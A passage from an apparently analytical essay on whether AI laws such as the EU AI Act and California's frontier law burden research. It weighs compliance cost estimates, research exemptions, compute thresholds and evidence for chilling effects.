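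The institute relies for its compliance costs on research done for the Commission in 2021, which put the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product. The estimate is older than the final text of the Act. The Act also gives small companies some relief, including simpler technical documentation, lower fees and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out products under supervision.

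The study found no difference in private funding between start-ups in different tiers. Investors might not have minded the cost of compliance, or they might have ignored it because the high-risk duties hadn't started. Those duties have since moved to December 2027 at the earliest, so it will be some time before anyone can tell which.

Other figures come from people with a stake in the answer. TechRound cites a February 2026 survey by ACT, apparently the trade association for app developers, in which 58% of EU and UK developers reported that regulation had delayed a launch. They estimated that legal uncertainty cost them an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year. The AI Act isn't UK law, though, so other rules may have caused some of those delays.

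*Making digital regulation work* describes interviews with 23 AI providers by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which a venture capital firm set up. It concludes that the timetable for the Act's technical standards is unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* summarises an earlier survey of over 100 AI start-ups. About half expected costs of roughly €160,000 to €330,000, in line with the EU's estimate, and 19% expected more.

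A company that wants lighter rules has a reason to give a high figure, and its forecast may differ from what it ends up paying. These studies also cover products, costs and funding but don't count experiments, papers or open models, so they are evidence about the AI business more than about research.

### Where the AI Act's research exemptions stop

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. An astronomer who trains a model to analyse telescope images therefore has no duties under the Act, however large the model is.

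The exemptions run out as research gets closer to the public. Suppose a university group writes a program that ranks job applicants.

| What the group does | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Tests the program on old applications | Exempt |
| Lets an employer try it on real applicants | Not exempt as pre-market research, because that exclusion leaves out testing in real-world conditions |
| Publishes it under an open-source licence | Exempt, unless someone puts it on the market or into service as a high-risk system |
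| Sells it to a recruitment agency | High-risk duties, once they take effect |

For the trial with real applicants, the Act as passed in 2024 requires informed consent and a testing plan that the national authority has approved. The trial can normally last up to six months and be extended once for the same length of time. In most cases the group can go ahead if the authority hasn't replied within 30 days. Waiting for approval delays the experiment, but for much less time than new staff had to wait at Hensley's laboratory, and a university would often need approval from its own ethics committee anyway.

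A developer who openly releases a general-purpose model is exempt from most of the technical documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose a systemic risk.

A university could afford to train a model at the lower threshold for general-purpose models, 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $140,000 at the chip prices assumed earlier. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. A university could argue that its release isn't commercial, but a start-up founded by the same researchers probably couldn't. The two could therefore have different duties for the same model.

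### How many developers do the frontier laws cover?

Supporters reply that tiers protect research, because they exempt most of it and make duties predictable for everyone else. The Future of Life Institute gives much the same argument for its own tiers.

The first part of the reply is correct for today's frontier laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted 5 to 10 American firms that build frontier systems, and the chairs of the EU's code of practice assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. The state laws use a compute threshold ten times the EU's, so they probably cover no more companies. University laboratories use far less compute than the state threshold.

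The EU's tiers of use cover many more companies than tiers for frontier developers do. If the Bavarian study is roughly right, about a quarter of German AI start-ups will have high-risk duties. The small number of frontier developers is therefore not evidence that a bill with tiers of use would spare research.

Counting regulated companies also leaves out the researchers who depend on their models. If one of those 5 to 15 companies stops publishing its weights because of a law, thousands of academics who have no duties under that law could lose a model they study. SB 1047's opponents were mainly worried about this. The current state laws give companies less reason to withhold weights because, unlike SB 1047, they contain no general duty to take reasonable care.

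The second part of the reply, that tiers make duties predictable, is only partly true in Europe. In the Bavarian study, 69 of the 628 start-ups (11%) couldn't be classified because the answer depended on details that weren't public or on how customers would use the product. The companies know more about their products than the researchers did, but they can't always know how customers will use them. Late standards and the postponement of the high-risk duties have made planning even harder.

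Critics add that a fixed threshold may eventually cover researchers it now exempts. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run of 10^26 FLOP that now costs nearly $140 million will cost a little over $4 million in ten years, which a large research grant could pay for. The threshold was meant for the most powerful models, but by then it could apply to ordinary university work.

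How much this matters depends on which duties apply. Most universities in that position would have only the lighter duties under the state laws. But a future legislature might attach heavier duties to the old threshold without checking who is now above it.

### Which mechanism has the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for compliance cost, although it comes from outside AI. Rogers found a large effect with a credible comparison, and the select-agent figures are consistent with this. Delay probably explains part of both results, but the separate evidence for it comes mostly from interviews. Avoidance is well documented in France, where firms can stay at 49 employees for years, but frontier developers grow too fast for many of them to stay just below a threshold.

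The claim that legal uncertainty holds back research has the weakest evidence, even though it was the main complaint of the academics who opposed SB 1047. The only evidence is surveys of people's fears and predictions about a bill that never became law. The complaint could still be right, because abandoned projects are hard to count.

California's law has applied since January 2026, so researchers can start to look for these effects directly. They could check whether training runs cluster just below 10^26 FLOP, and whether companies that cross the threshold become less likely to publish their weights. Because there are so few developers, it may take years to separate the law's effect from ordinary business decisions.
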